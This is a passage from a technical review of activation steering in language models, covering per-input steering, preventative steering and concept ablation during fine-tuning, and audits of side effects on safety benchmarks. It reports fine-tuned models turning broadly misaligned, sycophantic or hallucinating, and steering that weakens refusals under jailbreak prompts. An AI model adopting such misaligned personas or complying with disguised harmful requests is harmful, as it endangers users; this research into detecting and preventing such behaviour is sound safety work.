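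The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining to answer. On Llama-2-7B, steering with one average direction made answers more truthful but less informative, and the score fell from 0.567 to 0.509. With IDEEA it rose to 0.785. Averaged over six models, IDEEA's better variant improved the score by 34%, compared with 16% for the single direction and 17% for SEA, a method that applies the same projections to every input. Much of IDEEA's average gain comes from Gemma-2-2B, whose score doubled. Without that model, the gains are about 20% for IDEEA, 6% for the single direction and 21% for SEA. One of IDEEA's two variants had the best score on four of the six models, and SEA had the best on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing a direction for each input therefore worked better on average than using a single average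 direction, but it didn't always beat SEA's fixed projections.

Some inputs also tolerate less steering than others. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses how many layers to steer for each input, because steering the same number for every input made some outputs collapse. Its check prevents this by stopping the addition of layers early, which slightly weakens the target effect. Looser rules recovered the lost effect but brought back the collapses. The only rule that avoided both problems used the perplexity of the generated text, which required generating a separate answer for each number of layers considered.

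## Applying steering during fine-tuning

Steering fewer tokens or inputs means fewer edits, but the deployed model still runs with some of its activations altered. Developers who are about to fine-tune a model can instead apply the steering vector during training and remove it before deployment. The deployed model then runs on its weights alone, so there is no need to set a steering strength or check inputs at deployment, and no edits whose effects could compound over a long answer.

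Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in a 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Fine-tuning data may teach a model an unwanted trait along with the intended behavior. Preventative steering adds the vector for that trait during training, which is meant to keep the weights from encoding it.

Steering during fine-tuning can still cause side effects. The vector changes how training updates the weights, so the model may learn less of what it was meant to learn, or behaviors unrelated to the trait may change. Because these changes are in the weights, undoing them requires training the model again.

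### Why adding a trait can keep the weights from learning it

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training text more likely. If the text is full of malicious advice, moving the activations along a vector v for evil makes the text more likely, so the weights learn to produce that shift. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, supply the shift themselves by adding the vector at one layer, to every token:

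h → h + εv

Here ε is the steering strength during training. With the vector in place, the weights have less of the shift left to learn.

In an invented example, the model's activations start at 0 along v, and the training text is best fit at 3. Training with a steering vector that adds ε along v moves the weights until the activations, including the added ε, reach 3. Removing the vector at deployment then leaves the activations at 3 − ε.

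| Strength ε | Position at the start of training | Remaining distance to the best fit | Position after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| −2 | −2 | +5 | 5 |

At a strength of 5, the vector adds too much of the trait, training compensates by reducing it, and the deployed model ends up with less of the trait than it had originally. Subtracting the vector during training, as in the last row, makes the trait stronger.

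Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct broadly fit this explanation. Grant and colleagues computed the cosine between v and the direction in which training would move the activations. On malicious training text the cosine was 0.0122, so training pushed the activations toward evil. Adding the vector at a strength of 2 changed it to −0.0214, so training pushed them away from evil. The cosine also turned negative for five other traits, and for evil on three other models. Preventative steering also reduced evil in a model that already had the trait, by about as much as the same strength prevented in a fresh model. The example predicts this, since the final position depends on the training text and the vector but not on the starting point.

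The last row of the table also has a real counterpart. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, which makes them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they steered away from the misaligned direction during training, the rate of such answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model. Steering with random directions of the same length did not raise the rate. The result held in three training runs at each size.

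Grant and colleagues tested whether the direction of the push matters by changing it without adding any vector. Training on malicious text normally gave an evil score of 90.0 out of 100. When they forced the push along v to point away from evil at every layer, the score was 0.5. Forcing it toward evil while training on normal text raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. These runs lasted one epoch (one pass through the data) because longer ones made the model incoherent.

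However, a single direction is not the full explanation. Removing the push along v, instead of reversing it, left the evil score at 89.6, so the model can evidently learn the trait without that push. At a strength of 2, preventative steering left the deployed model's activations lower along v than before any training. The model still scored 33.3 for evil, whereas such a model in the invented example would have lost the trait entirely.

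Another common explanation is that the vector already makes the model more likely to produce the unwanted content in the training text, so the weights have less to learn. If so, adding the vector should reduce the loss on that text before training starts. Grant and colleagues found that it did so only up to a strength of about 1, with the lowest loss at 0.75. At 2, the loss was higher than with no vector. But the evil score after training kept falling, from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. So at the strengths that work best, the vector prevents the trait mostly by pushing the model further toward it than the training text does.

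Overshooting may also interfere with learning other things from the training data. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the malicious answers in capital letters. The model should still learn this harmless habit, which has nothing to do with the steering vector. At a preventative steering strength of 2, the evil score fell from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of capitals also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals.

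### Learning new facts without more hallucination

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce an unwanted trait. Training a model on a new fact teaches it to state something to which it previously assigned a low probability. The model may learn only the fact, or it may also become more likely to make other claims to which it assigns a low probability. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested whether a hallucination vector could prevent this broader change while still letting the model learn the facts.

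They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and to turn each fact into 20 short question-and-answer conversations. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these conversations. To test whether the model had learned the facts, they asked it one newly worded question about each. They measured hallucination separately by having the model answer 20 other questions ten times each, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

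Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%, but also increased hallucination. The 6% came from facts the model could infer from earlier events. Chen and Arditi tried adding the hallucination vector during training and, separately, subtracting it from the fine-tuned model at inference time, in each case at all layers and over a range of strengths. Either method could bring the hallucination score back to its original value of about 20.

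| Method | Strength | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 20 | about 6 |
| Fine-tuning only | – | above 20 | 93 |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | about 20 | 37 |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79 |

At matched strength, preventative steering kept about 84% of the accuracy gained in training, while inference-time steering kept about 36%. MMLU scores stayed close to normal at every strength of preventative steering, but inference-time steering lowered them substantially.

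The most likely reason for the difference is that inference-time steering affects newly learned facts and guesses alike. If the vector represents a tendency to state uncertain things, subtracting it from every answer would suppress both. During training, the weights can still store the facts while the vector supplies that tendency. The 14 points that preventative steering lost suggest that this separation is incomplete.

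The size of the advantage is less certain. As in the tests of SKOP, steering all layers probably made inference-time steering unusually harmful, and steering a single layer might have lost less accuracy at the same hallucination score. Steering only when the model seems unsure might also have helped. The comparison covers one model and one set of facts, and uses only 20 questions to judge whether hallucination is back to normal.

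Chen and Arditi also tested training data that doesn't teach the unwanted trait. They fine-tuned the same model on correct medical answers and, separately, on medical answers the model had written itself. Training a model on its own answers should barely change it, so any change must come mostly from the vector.

Neither dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Adding the evil vector during training left the evil score near zero, where it had started, but the sycophancy and hallucination vectors lowered the corresponding scores from their normal levels to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed.

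Chen and Arditi take this as evidence that preventative steering is unlikely to harm performance on clean data. The results rule out a large loss of knowledge, but they also show that the vector changes the model even when there is nothing to prevent, as the overshooting account predicts. The drop in sycophancy and hallucination may not be purely beneficial, because a model could achieve it by contradicting users more often or declining to answer, and MMLU measures neither.

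### Safety scores after preventative steering

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that MMLU would miss. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at one layer. They tried 13 strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3, and at each one they measured the trait, coherence, and scores on MMLU and three safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. StrongREJECT scores how useful the harmful answers are, and the unsafe part of XSTest measures how often the model complies with unsafe requests.

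MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. By these measures alone, preventative steering had almost no side effects. The table shows the trait expression remaining at strength 3 and the change in HarmBench attack success between strengths 0 and 3.

| Trait | Model | Trait expression at strength 3 (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) |
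|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |

Hallucination steering lowered attack success by 39 to 85 points, far more than it lowered hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. Someone measuring only hallucination and MMLU would have concluded that the vector had no effect.

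This could be a side effect of steering or a repair, depending on the point of comparison. Without steering, the models fine-tuned on hallucination data fulfilled 61–91% of the harmful requests, compared with 8–48% for those fine-tuned on sycophancy data. The hallucination data apparently weakened refusals by itself, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mainly counteracted this. They didn't run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so steering may have restored normal refusals or made the models refuse more than before. They also tested only unsafe requests, so a model that refused many harmless ones would score just as well.

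Results sometimes differed across safety benchmarks. On the two Qwen models, hallucination steering brought HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores close to zero, but compliance on XSTest leveled off at 25–30% for the 7B model and 37–43% for the 14B model. On Llama, attack success fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose again.

Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose by 3.7 points, while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success showed no net change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be chance, but the drops of 39 to 85 points are too consistent across models for chance to explain them.

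The audit can't show whether preventative or inference-time steering is safer at the same target effect. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering to the original models, which scored 4–34% for the traits, and preventative steering to models that scored 89–100% after ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods never reached the same level of trait expression. They also ran the safety benchmarks only for preventative steering. A fair comparison would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned models, as Chen and Arditi did, and run every benchmark for both methods.

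Preventative steering also suppressed the traits much less in the audit than in the fact-learning experiment. One difference is that Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Another is that the audit used training data chosen to teach the trait. Grant and colleagues found a similarly weak effect when they steered one layer of Qwen2.5-7B while training it on hallucination data. The score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

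### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deletes the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training instead of supplying it, so the model has to learn the task without that concept. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues developed the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) for cases where developers can't fix the training data, for example because they have no examples of the behavior they want to prevent.

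CAFT has three steps:

1. Find directions that the model might use for the unwanted lesson. One approach fine-tunes the model normally, subtracts the original model's activations, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which they differ most. Another uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, a person reads texts that strongly activate each direction and picks the unwanted concepts.
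2. Fine-tune the original model again while projecting those directions out of its activations. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts, the edit is h → h − UUᵀh.
3. Remove the projection and use the model normally.

With the projection in place, later layers receive no information along U, so they can't use the concept to fit the training text. Changes along U also no longer affect the loss, so the gradient along U is zero and earlier layers get no signal to produce the concept.

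The main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful in general. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes may recommend self-harm to users who ask about something else. Casademunt and colleagues wanted a model that still wrote the insecure code but gave normal answers elsewhere. This goal is unusual, but it makes the intended and unintended effects of training easy to measure separately.

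Some of the directions Casademunt and colleagues found were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. With PCA directions, they reported 18 times fewer misaligned answers on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and six times fewer on Mistral-Small-24B. SAE features also helped, but less. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives a tenfold reduction with no loss of performance on the training task.

Any method that slows down learning would reduce misalignment, so Casademunt and colleagues compared CAFT with training on fewer examples of insecure code. Among models with the same score for writing vulnerable code, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned. Like a matched-strength comparison of steering methods, this holds the intended effect equal. Removing random directions, or the top-ranked ones without checking their meaning, worked less well than CAFT.

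CAFT can also counter misleading cues that appear in all of the training data. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in training the right pronoun always matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. The tests reversed the cues, so a model that relied on them would answer wrongly. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy on these tests from near 0% to near 100%.

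For these tasks, SAE features worked better than PCA directions. CAFT failed when the model had to distinguish questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because Casademunt and colleagues couldn't find features that separated the two. The method depends on finding every direction that carries the concept, because a model may learn the unwanted lesson through any direction that was missed.

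### What the projection costs the intended task

Two later experiments got different results for how well the model still learns the intended task. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single misaligned direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with the random direction, so it kept most of the skill. Three training runs gave similar reductions in misalignment.

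In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful advice in one domain while removing a set of directions associated with a reckless speaker. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, and removing random directions had no effect. But the model's score for giving the harmful advice it was trained on also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000.

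The tasks may explain the difference. A model can write insecure code without behaving like a malicious person, but giving reckless advice may be part of the trait that Nadaf removed. Nadaf also points out that the scores for the trained behavior and for general misalignment came from the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all answers safer would lower both. A harmless fine-tuning task kept its full score under the same projection. CAFT therefore seems to weaken the intended lesson more when that lesson closely resembles the concept being removed, just as null-space steering does more damage when ordinary inputs closely resemble harmful ones.

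Drake and Eberstadt argue that removing a misaligned direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful, because steering away from that direction increased misalignment in their medical experiments. However, steering away subtracts a vector and moves the activations in one direction, while CAFT only deletes a component. Nadaf's data was also openly harmful, and deleting the component prevented misalignment completely. The two experiments used different model sizes and forms of fine-tuning, so testing both operations on the same model would settle the question.

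### Does CAFT work through activations or gradients?

Preventative steering adds an unwanted concept and CAFT removes one, yet both can prevent the same trait, possibly because CAFT sometimes works as preventative steering by accident. Zero is not a neutral position in the residual stream. If ordinary activations have a component of −4 along a vector for evil, setting that component to 0 shifts them by 4 toward evil.

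Casademunt and colleagues tested the two effects of the projection separately. One variant changed the activations but let gradients pass as if nothing had been removed, while the other blocked the gradients along U and left the activations unchanged. They compared both variants with full CAFT on the two models from the insecure-code test.

| Variant | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Change activations only | Slightly worse than full CAFT | No reduction in misalignment |
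| Block gradients only | Did not work | Most of the effect of full CAFT |

A follow-up experiment replaced CAFT's projection with a constant vector, the average component that CAFT removes. Subtracting this vector during training shifts activations as CAFT does, and it reduced misalignment in the model where changing activations had worked. In the other model, adding the vector worked instead. Recovering nearly the full effect required scaling the vector by a factor of three to five.

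The likely explanation is that in one model, CAFT happened to shift the activations toward misalignment, so it acted much like preventative steering. In the other, the shift was away from misalignment or didn't matter, and CAFT worked by blocking gradients. Casademunt and colleagues don't know why blocking gradients was enough in only one model. They suggest that a model may learn misalignment through other directions if any are easy enough to use.

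Two other studies support this last point. Grant and colleagues removed the gradient along the evil vector, and Qwen2.5-7B still became just as evil. Nadaf prevented the weights from updating along the targeted directions instead of deleting those directions from the activations, and misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. These interventions differ from the gradient-only variant of CAFT, but all three leave the concept available in the activations, and in most cases the model still learned the unwanted trait.

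It helps developers to check the direction of the shift before training. To prevent a trait that the model can already express, adding the trait's vector is more predictable than deleting a component, because setting the component to zero may shift the activations in the wrong direction. CAFT makes more sense for misleading cues. A model that should ignore gender needs to lose information in both directions, and adding a constant vector would not remove it.

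### How the training-time methods compare

A simpler alternative is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to show the unwanted trait and omits the instruction afterwards. Grant and colleagues compared it with preventative steering, choosing strengths at which the model learned the harmless capital-letter habit about equally well with either method. With inoculation prompting, the model learned slightly more of the habit (54.8% against 50.8%) and showed slightly less evil (31.5 against 37.5). Preventative steering therefore had no advantage in preventing a new trait, but it was much better at reducing one the model already had.

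Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, made a broader comparison on nine tasks, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Training on each dataset produced a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. They measured both traits on unrelated prompts. This is a harder test than insecure code because the wanted trait also has to carry over to new prompts, so a method that stops the model from generalizing would fail.

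Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best average trade-offs among the existing methods across the nine tasks. CAFT did less well, and a KL penalty on neutral prompts did worst, even though Riché and colleagues chose its best setting for each task. A KL penalty discourages all changes on unrelated prompts, including the wanted ones. Their own method replaces the steering vector with a small set of added weights trained to show the unwanted trait, and discards them after fine-tuning. It did better than preventative steering on average, but the confidence intervals were wide and results varied a lot between tasks.

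Another option is to penalize the unwanted concept instead of adding or deleting it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first train a misaligned copy of the model and use an SAE to find 20 features that can both cause and reduce its misalignment. They then fine-tune the original model with an extra loss term, which is zero unless a feature moves beyond its original value in the misaligned direction. With K⁺ for the features that rise in the misaligned copy, their part of the penalty is

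λ Σ max(0, z_k − z_k,original)², summed over k in K⁺

where z_k is the activation of feature k and λ sets the strength. A matching term covers features that fall. Decreasing a feature in K⁺ costs nothing, so the penalty leaves more freedom than a full projection.

On Llama-3.1-8B, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. Performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Across a range of settings, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM had a better trade-off between reducing misalignment and preserving performance on the trained task than preventative steering, inoculation prompting, inference-time steering and a KL penalty. This is strong evidence that BLOCK-EM works well for narrow tasks. The comparison doesn't show how well it preserves a wanted trait that should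 generalize, which Riché and colleagues tested.

BLOCK-EM reliably suppressed misalignment after one epoch, but misalignment gradually returned with further training, even with a strong penalty. Freezing all layers after the penalized one did not prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model, misalignment disappeared, so it still depended on that layer's activations. They then searched the layer again and found new features that could produce misalignment. Penalizing these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower, which suggests that the model had learned to represent the same trait in directions the penalty didn't cover.

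## Whether preserved benchmark scores mean preserved behavior

Most claims that a steering method does little damage rest on a few scores, such as MMLU, GSM8K, fluency or KL divergence on neutral prompts. But in the audit of preventative steering by Tang and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests sometimes fell sharply while MMLU barely changed. If that is common, a method can preserve benchmark scores and still change much of what users see.

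### What an unchanged score can hide

Benchmark accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, measures preserved ability as accuracy with steering minus accuracy without it, so the difference is zero if steering turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right. *CorrSteer* (2025), which steers with SAE features, counts changed answers instead. On MMLU, steering Gemma-2-2B changed 879 answers and fine-tuning changed 2,724, although both reached comparable accuracy. About 21% of the answers that steering changed went from right to wrong, half the share for fine-tuning. This amounts to roughly 180 newly wrong answers with steering and 1,100 with fine-tuning.

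Low KL on neutral prompts leaves a different gap. Luo and colleagues built a vector against sycophancy for Qwen3-14B and set it, its exact opposite and hundreds of random directions to nearly the same KL on neutral prompts. They then measured the model's preference for the answer that wasn't sycophantic. The vector raised this score by 4.23 and its opposite lowered it by 3.90, while 95% of fully random directions raised it by less than 2.35. Their formula for small edits explains the spread:

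Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Here s is the behavior score, ∇s is the direction in which it rises fastest, κ is the KL on neutral prompts, and F is the Fisher matrix. A KL budget fixes κ but not how closely the vector v aligns with ∇s. The budget is also weaker than it looks because the change in behavior scales with the square root of κ, so cutting κ to a hundredth cuts the change only to a tenth.

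A benchmark score may also be preserved for only one kind of input. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B on instructions in English, then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A difference-in-means vector had the same target effect in English as in the other languages, a gain of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. But relevance to the instruction fell by 0.61 in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, which included prompting and fine-tuning.

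### General ability, related behavior and robustness

Goyal and Daumé applied their three kinds of check to steering against overrefusal, or refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Their general checks were fluency, MMLU and GSM8K. The control check measured how often the model still responded safely to plainly harmful requests. The robustness check repeated this measurement with 25 jailbreak prompts, each added to 100 harmful requests.

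Goyal and Daumé compared the difference in means with four other methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe uses a classifier's weights as the vector, while a supervised vector is trained to make the desired answers more likely. ReFT-r1 combines the goals of these two methods. Partial orthogonalization makes the overrefusal vector perpendicular to a vector for justified refusals, then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. Goyal and Daumé included justified refusals in the training data so that every method had a chance to preserve them.

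The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score (%) | 74.8 | 48.8 | 93.0 | 66.8 |
| Difference-in-means | +17.0 | −2.3 | −2.5 | −18.8 |
| Linear probe | +15.0 | −2.0 | −4.3 | −16.0 |
| Supervised vector | +9.5 | −11.3 | +1.8 | −12.3 |
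| ReFT-r1 | +14.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −16.8 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +13.3 | −0.3 | +1.8 | −14.0 |

Four methods passed the general checks on every model. The supervised vector failed them on Qwen2.5-7B, where MMLU fell by 29 points and GSM8K by 17. On the control check, the linear probe lost 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B, and difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 each lost 7 or 8 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Only partial orthogonalization passed both kinds of check on all four models.

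Robustness was much worse, with safety under jailbreaks falling by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. The methods can't be ranked by their averages because their target effects differ. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, three methods each produced a 10-point increase in the share of harmless requests answered, and safety under jailbreaks fell by similar amounts with all three (14 to 18 points).

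Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. In a plot of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless-looking requests would act on them too. The plot shows only two dimensions of one layer, but the explanation fits the results for partial orthogonalization. That method protects the direction the model uses to refuse plainly harmful requests, which may matter little for disguised ones. Training on jailbreaks might protect against known attacks, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that it would protect against new ones.

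The problem also occurs outside refusals. Models steered to trust a supplied document when it contradicts their training kept their general ability and could still answer without a document. But irrelevant or misleading documents misled them more often.

### Side effects across seven areas of safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects without first choosing a related behavior. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in three ways: toward answering harmful requests, away from hallucination, and away from bias. They then measured changes on 17 datasets. Besides the three steered areas, these cover reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking. Two of their five methods remove a difference-in-means direction from the activations, and the other three add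 a vector. They summarize the side effects in one number, called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the steered area, and improvements count as much as losses.

Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% whatever was steered. Social behaviors and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10% on Llama and around 5% on the other two models. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of this. Part of the difference may come from the test format. The reasoning tests are multiple choice with a single-token answer, while the social tests used open answers of up to 64 tokens. Steering might have damaged written reasoning considerably more than these tests show. But the moral and political tests are also multiple choice, so format can't explain the whole difference.

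The side effects were hard to predict from the behavior being steered. Steering against answers that contradict a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. On Llama, two methods that both reduced unsupported claims had opposite effects on how often the model contradicted a given text. An audit of one vector is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of another vector for the same behavior, or of the same method on another model.

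Siu and colleagues also tested two ways to limit side effects. The first, their default, discards any vector that produces a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. For harmful requests and hallucination, steering was also at least as effective without the check, so some of the increase in entanglement may come from stronger steering. The second drops the KL check and steers only when the input passes a test like the one in CAST. For harmful requests, this was as effective as unchecked steering on all three models, and entanglement was closer to the default level. This comparison is better evidence that a method reduces side effects, because both versions had similar effects on the target behavior.

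For hallucination, conditional steering was generally more effective than either alternative, with slightly more entanglement than the default. It did badly for bias. Siu and colleagues suggest that the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the test triggered steering too often. Even when conditional steering worked, it sometimes damaged other behavior. Reducing hallucination in Llama this way also made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

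Some of the low entanglement scores probably reflect weak steering. Siu et al. scaled each vector to length 1 and tried strengths of at most 3. In Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev et al. and Soo et al. got their best results with strengths as high as 80 to 100 for vectors of the same length. On that model, contrastive activation addition had almost no effect on answers to harmful requests, so it had little chance to disturb other behavior.

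### Measuring 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether fluent text means unchanged behavior. For each vector, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which every sampled answer stayed fluent, meaning that it was not repetitive and that steering raised its perplexity by no more than 20%. They measured side effects only within that range, except for three vectors on one model that later turned out to exceed it, so almost all the side effects they found were in text that had passed a fluency check.

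Their models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six settings: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a behavior such as empathy can't change visibly on prompts that never call for it. For each prompt and vector, the model wrote four answers at each of five strengths. A judge model scored all 20 answers on each of the 67 behaviors, and Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores:

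M_ij = average over prompts of the slope of behavior j's score against the strength of vector i

Multiplying each slope by the width of the range of steering strengths gives the side effect over that range. If the empathy score rises from 2.0 to 2.3 across the range, the side effect is +0.3. Doing this for all pairs gives a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each affected one.

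The matrix is often asymmetric. In 18–26% of the pairs where steering each behavior changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict this asymmetry, because similarity is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviors left out of the fit, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

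A steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction also failed as a safety check, because it did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusals in any of the three models. This seems to contradict the earlier work that Li and Kasneci cite, in which overlap with the refusal direction predicted damage. Both results could be right, because the earlier work measured resistance to harmful requests, including attacks, while Ong and colleagues used borderline requests and no jailbreaks. Even so, a low cosine similarity is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

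The weakest part of the measurement is the judge. A second judge model's scores correlated with the first's at 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings and the judge's met the preset standard for agreement on only four, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. The matrices show that something changed, but a column's label may not describe the change well.

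### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix from text written without any steering. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, recorded activations at the layer where they would add the vector and at a later layer, and fitted two things. The first is a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The second is a probe r_j for each behavior, a list of weights that estimates the judge's score for behavior j from the later activation. The forecast for the effect of vector v_i on behavior j is

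M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

so W carries the vector to the later layer, and the probe measures how much of behavior j it contains there.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows how this allows asymmetry. Let the vectors for behaviors A and B be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let each behavior's probe equal its vector. Let W have rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).

| Steered behavior | Vector at the later layer | Forecast for A | Forecast for B |
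|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |

Steering A raises B, and steering B lowers A. The cosine between the two vectors is zero, which would suggest no effect either way.

To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues flagged the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest. The forecast got the direction right for 68% of flagged cases on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50–58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity reached 66%, 75% and 67% on its own flagged cases, and the difference from the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranked a new vector's side effects better than cosine similarity did, and that it covers behaviors with no working steering vector.

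The forecast is less useful for finding the largest side effects. It flagged only 18–23% of the large effects, though it predicted the direction of those correctly at least 90% of the time. Ong and colleagues got better results with a simpler rule: for each vector, pick the five behaviors that other vectors changed most on average. Of these picks, 42–54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% of the forecast's top five. The rule requires an earlier audit of the same model with other vectors.

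### Using a forecast to choose what to protect

The two predictions could guide the choice of neutral prompts for a preservation method. An operator would list the behaviors that earlier vectors disturbed most, use the forecast to see how the new vector is likely to change each one, and drop those where the change is welcome. They would then write prompts that could elicit the remaining behaviors. These prompts could go into the neutral set for a KL penalty or the ordinary examples for SKOP. Li and Kasneci made such a choice by hand but didn't protect arithmetic, which their corrected vectors still harmed.

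The forecast could also be used to adjust the vector directly. Since (W v) · r_j equals v · (Wᵀr_j), a vector perpendicular to Wᵀr_j has a predicted effect of zero on behavior j. In the example, Wᵀr for B is (0.5, 1). Removing the component of A's vector along that direction leaves (0.8, −0.4), which W maps to (1, 0). The forecast for A is still +1, and the forecast for B is now zero.

Ong and colleagues proposed the forecast as a guide to auditing but did not test either of these uses. The second is riskier because they attribute most of the forecast's error to the probes, and an inaccurate probe would protect the wrong direction. The axis from elaborate to terse answers also accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. If the target lies on that axis, as brevity does, protecting the other behaviors on it might remove most of the steering effect.

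### The case for benchmarks and the case for audits

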